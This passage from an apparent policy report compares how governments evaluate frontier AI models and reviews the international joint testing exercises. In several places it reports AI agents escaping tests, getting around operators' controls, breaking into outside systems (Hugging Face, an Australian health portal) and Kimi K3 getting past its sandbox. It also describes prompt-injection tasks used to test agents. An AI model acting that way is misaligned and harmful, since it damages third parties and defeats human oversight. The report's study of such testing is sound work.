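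California took up the idea within a week. In an order of 18 September, Newsom asked for advice on whether to require on-site verifiers at frontier laboratories and outside checks of the safety documents companies file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order also moved up the deadlines in the new laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives them as 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet and 1 December 2027 for the auditor register.

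The advice came on 18 November. As Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes it, the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies had to follow, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters lists further proposals:

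- The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.
- Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- They would disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

These proposals respond to the weaknesses of SB 53 and SB 813. They also bring back the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted when Newsom first asked for them. Anthropic's spokesman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. He had helped write the Carnegie report before joining the company. Such moves are common in a small field. Another of the Carnegie writers now works for California's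 Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers works for OpenAI.

If California adopted the recommendations in full, it would gain the legal authority to evaluate models and a way to stop a dangerous one, which are the first and last of the five conditions. It has neither under the laws in force in December 2026. The state can demand reports and punish companies for false ones, but it cannot require companies to provide access to their models. It does better on the conditions of a published method and disclosed findings, because SB 53 requires companies to publish their own accounts of both, although they choose how much detail to give.

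The recommendations do less to make results valid and repeatable than they seem to, because a compulsory standard is only as reliable as the science it is based on. The state could start with requirements that don't depend on a settled test, such as access to models without safeguards, complete logs and a second team to repeat the most important evaluations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January 2027.

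### Federal attempts to override the states

The states' ability to enforce these laws depends partly on federal policy. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI in favour of a uniform national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to let the federal government override state AI rules, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

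Supporters of a single national law argue that frontier models are the same in every state, so 50 sets of audits would waste scarce experts' time and might impose contradictory duties. The three state laws are similar enough that duplication and conflict have not yet become serious problems, and SB 813 requires California's agency to accept equivalent audits from elsewhere where practicable. Wiener objected that the federal government was refusing to regulate AI while telling the states not to regulate it either. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

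Hashim and colleagues reported in November that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal floor for AI legislation. A floor would normally let California require more than the national minimum, such as compulsory audits. A federal law that overrode state rules altogether could cancel SB 53 before California had learned much from it.

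## Voluntary government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom, 2025 to 2026

While California and New York were writing their laws, the US federal government gave up the little legal authority it had over frontier AI. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the only federal requirement to report safety test results. Britain had never had such a requirement. Since then, testers in both governments have seen only the models that developers agreed to show them. In the autumn of 2026, the British testers learned that they also needed the White House's agreement to see models.

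### From safety institute to CAISI

The American institute continued to operate after the order ended. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It still worked through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised the number of large developers that had agreed to government testing from two to five.

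CAISI reported at the time that it had carried out more than 40 evaluations. There appears to be no official count of how many the public can read. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without the Chinese company's permission. An unpublished evaluation can still lead a developer to fix a fault before release, but outsiders don't learn whether there was a fault or whether the developer fixed it.

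By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. It also had no permanent head. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At full price, the model access that METR used for its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face would cost 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

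Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is hard to know how much has changed. The arrangement would matter less if CAISI still published its evaluations, because readers could check whether its conclusions had softened.

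The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change is in line with an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order to create a second route for testing, run mainly by security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its cyber defence agency). They had to consult the Department of Commerce, to which CAISI belongs, but the order does not mention CAISI.

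The scheme works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
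4. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe this period as a preview before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could start work at the end of January, two months before the public got the model.

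Thirty days is reasonable, and slightly longer than the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. But the order makes this a maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer could provide its model for only two days and still comply with the framework.

The order makes most sense as a way to give defenders a head start. Another part of it sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A model that can find a vulnerability in a hospital's software can also help the hospital fix it. Early access can help defenders in this way even if nobody has the power to stop a release, but only if hospitals and banks patch their systems before attackers get a model of similar ability.

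The scheme has bigger gaps as a way to evaluate risk. The government may never examine a model whose developer chooses not to ask. Designation doesn't oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay anything. The threshold covers only hacking, so the scheme would exclude a model that gave novices a great deal of help with a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to make testing compulsory, though Congress could still do so by law.

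### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had already seen the document or when companies would start to use it. The testing metrics were also undisclosed, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

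The timing made the secrecy more awkward. The framework arrived weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not released it on 10 September, and there was no sign of its publication by early December.

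The June order makes the benchmarking process classified, with good reason, but it does not require the voluntary framework around that process to be secret. The government could tell the public how a developer applies, how long testers usually get, who can become a trusted partner and what happens to the results, without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also affects competition, because a large company that has read the framework can plan its releases around it, while a smaller competitor has to guess at the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The details matter particularly to developers who publish their models' weights, because a staged release to trusted partners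 may be hard to combine with a model that anyone can download.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House turned to what Trump called "self-policing" on 29 September, when six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, when the president ordered a system for government scrutiny of models before release.

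The accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models with internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor monitors safety, and an independent committee of the board reviews compliance. The accord covers more than the June framework because its controls extend to biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and they apply during training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. However, running all four layers is up to each company, and the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do.

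CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration and the companies agreed some dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim for its board committee to have met. The auditors may therefore start work before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The accord also leaves open how to tell whether an auditor knows how to test for dangerous abilities, a problem California also faced.

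CAISI has published one useful document, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which it issued with the NSA and CISA in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they deal with agents that get around their operators' controls without being instructed to. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. Anyone can read and criticise the practices, but they only cover how to respond to a failure and don't measure how likely one is.

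A report and a bill could change the federal position. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, must report on the risks and opportunities of AI by around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October 2026. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, the proposed federal floor for AI legislation, in July 2026. It had not become law by November, so it gave federal testers no new powers.

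### What the British institute tests and publishes

Britain's institute has had an easier two years than CAISI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. It tests models before and after release for their ability to hack, help with biological and chemical weapons, and act without supervision. It also tests how persuasive the models are and whether their safeguards hold.

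*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use its Inspect software. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government's October 2026 budget promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

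The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal of research, including a report on trends across frontier models, a large study of AI persuasion that appeared in the journal *Science*, and a comparison of hacking skills which found that leading models with public weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Comparisons like this help governments judge how much time they have to prepare. The institute can test models with public weights without asking their developers.

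The institute says much less about some of the models that developers show it in confidence. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others. If the public doesn't know which models are being tested, it can't notice when results are not published. The institute also still keeps some of its own tests private, as it did in 2024.

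On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the letter the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

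The institute published this unwelcome finding even though it depends on the companies' goodwill, which is some evidence that it can still speak freely. Publishing a bad result for one company's next product would be a harder test of its independence, because a warning about the whole field is easier to publish.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations had the model. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships with developers let it test a range of models that represented industry-wide jumps in capability.

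On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises the report, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the administration wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

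Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Those 17 days run from Politico's report to the first news that the restriction had ended, so the institute may have gone without some models for longer. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model besides Mythos 5.1.

If a new model can find serious holes in widely used software, the American government will understandably want to repair its own systems before sharing the model, even with an ally. But the delay removes the second team that made the joint tests of 2024 so useful. If only one government tests a model before release and no longer publishes what it finds, nobody outside that government and the developer can catch the government's mistakes in time.

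### Why Britain still has no law

The British government promised an AI bill in July 2024 but had not introduced it by 14 September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one and a single regulator. In October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendments would cover AI systems that escape control and the reporting and review of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

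Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute says in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also points out that the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. A hospital can report an attack, but it may have no way of knowing that the attacker was an AI agent that had escaped from a test on another continent. The developer would have the agent's logs.

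Burnham took a stronger tone on 30 November, when he said humans must always remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but he did not announce any requirement to hand over a model.

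The government has probably held back partly because it has a lot to lose. Nearly all the models that the institute wants to test belong to American companies, which now cooperate voluntarily but could become more guarded if the institute became part of a regulator. The government also hopes that AI will bring investment, and it has to deal with an American president who dismisses worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

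A British law would not have prevented the September dispute, because it could not override an instruction from Washington. The EU had legal powers and still waited a long time for Mythos. Narayan made the same point more diplomatically, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A law would still help in less dramatic cases. It could guarantee the institute a working version of the model and a minimum testing period, which it lacked when it tested o1. It could also protect the institute from a company that changed its mind. Even in a dispute with Washington, a legal duty would give a company that wanted to sell in Britain a reason to ask for an exception to the American request.

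### The case for voluntary and partly secret testing

The best evidence for the voluntary approach comes from comparing Britain with the EU. The British institute tested frontier models before release for about two years while the EU was still preparing to use its powers. The EU's AI Office mainly sent written questions in its first four months of enforcement. A legal right to test a model is of little use without people who can do the testing, and Britain had those people before the EU did.

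Cooperation has advantages that are hard to write into a law. A developer's engineers can explain why a model keeps failing to use a tool, remove a filter that gets in the way, or supply a version trained without refusals. If a bad result could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers may want to approve every answer the engineers give. Voluntary schemes can also change quickly. The White House went from an executive order to a finished framework in two months, while in the EU the Commission's powers began two years after the Act entered into force.

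Hacking is a defensible place for a government to start testing. The case for secrecy is strongest there, because the NSA knows about attacks that nobody has made public, and a classified test can use them without revealing them. Testers can also check success most easily in hacking, because a model either breaks into the practice system or doesn't.

But the arguments for voluntary testing and for secret testing are separate, and neither supports the whole American arrangement. Testing can be mandatory and still confidential, since regulators in other industries compel companies to hand over trade secrets and then protect them. Governments can also publish the results of voluntary tests, as the joint reports of 2024 showed.

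The lack of a duty to submit models for testing matters most when a company has something to hide or is in a hurry. A developer that expects a good result has little reason to refuse, and may even want the publicity, but one that fears a bad result shortly before a major launch can decline, offer a weaker version or shorten the testing. The models the government tests may therefore look safer than those of the industry as a whole. The private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted face the same problem because, as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit their access and stop using them.

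If the results of a government test are secret and the developer releases the model on schedule, the public also cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or found a serious danger that the developer ignored. American car regulation avoids this problem because the government crash-tests cars itself, publishes the results and sets national safety standards.

The focus on hacking is a problem for the June framework in particular, because CAISI's remit and the accord also cover biological and chemical threats. Even within cyber, a benchmark of ability measures what a model can do when a tester asks it to break in. It misses an important part of the risk, because agents may do things nobody asked for, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing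 how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will record a success even if the agent made a huge mistake on the way.

### Both countries on the five conditions

The table shows the position in December 2026. The American column covers the federal government only.

| Condition | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to evaluate | None; the reporting duty of 2023 has gone | None |
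| Published method | Partial: incident practices are public, but the testing framework and cyber benchmark are secret | Partial: software and research are public, but some tests are private |
| Valid, repeatable results | Outsiders can't tell | Outsiders can check some published work, but not the private tests |
| Disclosed findings | CAISI has stopped publishing | Partial: trends, research and some results |
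| Consequence for release | None that follows from a test | None |

The United States has gone backwards since 2024, when it had a reporting duty, a published draft method and an institute that published detailed results. It has since gained agreements with three more developers and a classified test that may well be better than any in public use. If the NSA's benchmark is good, American officials could know more about the dangers of frontier models than they did two years ago, even though less information is public.

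The last row needs a qualification. The federal government has no power to block a model for doing badly on a test, but it can restrict one for other reasons. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. The administration rejects mandatory licensing at home, but it kept American models from users abroad without publishing a threshold that developers could use to predict the restriction.

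Britain's institute can do more than it could in 2024, but its legal powers have not changed. It has more money, more tools in common use and a longer list of published work, and it has warned the prime minister that current safety techniques may not be enough. In October Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he has no legal power to stop them from releasing one.

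## China, other countries and attempts at common methods, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 the Chinese government could already keep a chatbot off the market, a power the British government still lacks. But China's compulsory tests covered the content of a model's answers rather than its dangerous capabilities. Chinese officials have since written a good deal about the risks of weapons and loss of control, but much less about how to test models for those risks.

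### What China's frameworks say about dangerous capabilities

In September 2025, TC260, the standards committee behind the content tests, and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Both bodies work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Contributors to the framework included research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework is not binding, but that earlier guidance of this kind quickly led to technical standards.

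The first version, from 2024, had already said that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Version 2.0 says more about weapons, warning that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems that look up documents while answering. One of its remedies is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This might help, but a model can learn a lot of relevant biology from ordinary papers, so only a capability test could show whether it had worked. For loss of control, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would also need testing on an agent that was trying to get around them.

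The framework calls for an "AI safety assessment system" but doesn't provide one. It introduces a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A hospital regulator could use these grades to decide how strict to be, but a tester couldn't use them to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, and that political control of content remained the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. The content tests became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

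TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out a year later, on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says that models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control the speed and direction of progress. The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under supervision.

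China has also begun to write rules for AI agents. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. Officials have started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the standard includes a repeatable test and a pass mark, China will have a binding test with a fixed limit for one of the main frontier risks, which neither the EU nor the United States has.

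In another, less ambitious project, the Chinese authorities have started to build a safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. These are real problems for users, but a model could do well on both and still be good at hacking.

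### Who tests in China

The Chinese government relies on duties for developers, state standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. Several research bodies work on frontier risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a safety benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. Outsiders can read this research, but a company's permission to launch a model does not depend on it.

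There is no sign that China's regulator publishes results from tests for dangerous capabilities, or requires such tests before a launch. It may run them in private, as the American government does. Chinese officials also seem to doubt that the methods are ready. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, wrote in January 2026 that safety testing was becoming harder and that defences were still at an exploratory stage.

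### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers systems trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that the government set and that matches California's. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The developer chooses the tests. The government has said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

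Japan put promoting AI ahead of regulating it. Its 2025 AI law supports research and use, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties and the government's guidelines for business are voluntary, so frontier developers in Japan can decide for themselves whether to test for dangerous capabilities.

Singapore has no such duty either, but it offers companies practical help. It has run a sandbox for evaluating generative AI since 2023, and in 2025 it organised a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testers. These programmes mostly concern applications, such as a bank's chatbot, where the tester can define what the system should and shouldn't do. Singapore's main contribution on frontier risk has been to the joint exercises of the international network of institutes.

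### Australia's promised law

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies would have to manage serious risks, secure their models, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Officials told Information Age that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

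In early December the duties were still proposals. The announcement included no draft bill, start date or threshold for which models the law would cover. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still writing the legislation. The government had earlier hoped to introduce it by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

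Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although the EU can already demand a model and test it. Australia would go further than the EU if a state institute had to evaluate every frontier model sold in the country, because the EU's AI Office chooses which models to test. The institute would need many more skilled people than a regulator that only checks documents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where these people would come from and how anyone would know they were capable.

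Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since suggested placing evaluators inside the laboratories, with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using some of the information in a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise that company. This protection addresses the worry that companies will be discouraged from looking for problems if they have to report them. Regulators could still investigate independently.

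| Country | Legal authority | Published method | Valid, repeatable results | Disclosed findings | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for public services | For content; agent standard in draft | Outsiders can't tell | Names of approved services; research by institutes | Yes, for content |
| South Korea | Partial: large developers must report | Developers choose | Outsiders can't tell | To the ministry | None set for a bad result |
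| Japan | None | Voluntary guides | Not established | Left to companies | None |
| Singapore | None | Open toolkits | Partly studied in joint exercises | Joint reports; otherwise left to companies | None |
| Australia | Proposed | Not yet written | Not yet tested | Proposed for company frameworks | Penalties proposed |

### The institutes' joint exercises

A small country could save a lot of work by accepting another country's test results, but only if two competent teams would get roughly the same answer. The international network of institutes has run a series of exercises to find out what a common test would require.

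The network ran a first trial with Llama 3.1 in late 2024, then tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led this second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, on agents, was the largest at the time and involved institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States and China did not take part, although its hacking tests used software that the American centre had written.

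By February 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits its role, since it develops methods and has no power to approve models. That month it published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

#### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves of the third exercise. In the first, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk the user didn't know about, such as posting a batch of messages when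 one contained a password. People and two other AI models then marked each attempt as safe or unsafe.

The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures reflect the agents' competence as well as their safety. An agent passed if it ignored a hidden instruction, even if it hadn't recognised the text as an instruction. It failed if it tried to do a harmless task but couldn't use the tool, as happened in about 30% of the attempts at harmless tasks in English. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

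The AI judges and human markers disagreed on how to mark 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The human markers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

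The Canadian team gives the better agent's pass rate in English as 57.1% (89 of 156 tasks), while the French team gives it as 60%. The French team may have left out eight tasks as impossible to judge, which would make 89 passes equal to 60%. A regulator with a pass mark of 58% would have to specify in advance how to calculate the rate.

Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes for marking, so this half of the exercise compared the institutes' marking more than their testing. Each model did each task only once per language. A score near 50% on the 156 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points.

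#### Which settings change a hacking score

In the second half, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two models with public weights. They used Cybench and an easier set called Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. After agreeing on a common setup, each team changed different settings to see how the scores changed.

| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
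|---|---|
| Limit on the text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Prompts with extra instructions on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the main tools | No significant effect overall; the models mostly found other ways to do the same thing |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | One model got worse at high settings; the other barely changed |
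| The set of tasks | The largest effect: the better model solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |

This is fairly encouraging for repeatability, because two teams could differ in several small ways and still get similar scores. But the last row shows that a score means little without the name of the test. The results may not apply to stronger models, which could make better use of a larger limit.

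Results on individual tasks were much less stable than the averages. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. A team that tried each task once could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a particular skill. The uncertainty in the average fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the practice computer couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues think stronger models could have worked around many of these faults, but the faults may have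 made these two models look less capable than they were. Two teams that use the same faulty test can get matching results that are both wrong.

The report's detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but its summary attributes the decline to Model F. Readers can't rerun the tests to check which is correct, because the institutes did not name the models.

The exercise also did not provide the independent replication that was missing in 2024. The three teams changed different settings, and the main analysis pools their runs. It therefore shows how a setting affects a score, but not how much scores would differ between three teams following identical instructions.

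### A survey of 24 countries

In November 2026, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference tried to measure how ready governments are for frontier risks. Its researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to place 24 countries in tiers on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six areas. They counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

Laws and institutions did best, with 51% of scores in the top two tiers. Technical safety and evaluation had 34%, and verification and compliance 36%. The figures for particular abilities are more useful:

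- 11 countries had relatively stable arrangements for safety research and modelling risk.
- Fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming, system tests and safety audits.
- Slightly more than 40% had them for independent verification.
- Six had them for reporting incidents and near misses.
- Five had them for controlling how companies deploy models.

The pattern is plausible and fits what has happened in Europe and America, where laws have come faster than tests. But the study measures whether a country has arrangements, so a country could score well for red-teaming without a test that works. Because the study relies on public information, a classified benchmark, such as the American one, may add little to a country's score. The sample also includes countries with no frontier developer, and the best policy for some of them may be to use other countries' results.

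The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference, though one of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included several foreign organisations and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and MiniMax. The study avoids ranking countries, and the makeup of its writing group is no reason to dismiss it. But choosing indicators and tiers takes judgement, so differences of two or three percentage points deserve little weight until a second team from elsewhere has scored the same countries.

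### What stands in the way of mutual recognition

The World Internet Conference recommends starting with shared methods and joint tests, and moving only gradually to mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results. Electrical goods and aircraft parts already cross borders on this basis. Mutual recognition is harder for AI models, partly because a country that shares a good test of hacking or biological ability may reveal what it knows about attacks. The White House was unwilling even to let Britain test some new models before American agencies had finished with them. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has described advanced American models as a possible threat to his country's critical infrastructure. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is worthwhile and requires much less trust than relying on each other's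 tests.

Countries also disagree over what counts as a risk, which makes it harder to agree on common methods. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official documents use it for political content as well as for weapons. A Chinese content certificate and a British hacking test would cover different risks, so officials in one country could not rely much on the other's results. But Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. Countries could recognise each other's results for one danger, such as help with pathogens, and leave the rest to national rules.

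Politics makes even that difficult. When the heads of American companies called for slower development in September, a China Daily editorial compared their plan to a club with rules "drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The complaint has some merit, since neither China nor its developers helped write the plan.

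Language is a more practical problem. The joint exercise found no consistent ranking of languages by safety, so nobody can test a model in English and apply a fixed correction for Hindi. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human markers are most needed in those languages. A country could accept a foreign result on a model's knowledge of biology and still want to test the model's safeguards in the country's own languages.

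Any government can repeat a test on an open-weight model, the kind many Chinese developers favour, without asking permission. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of its test environment while the British institute was testing it. Access to the weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

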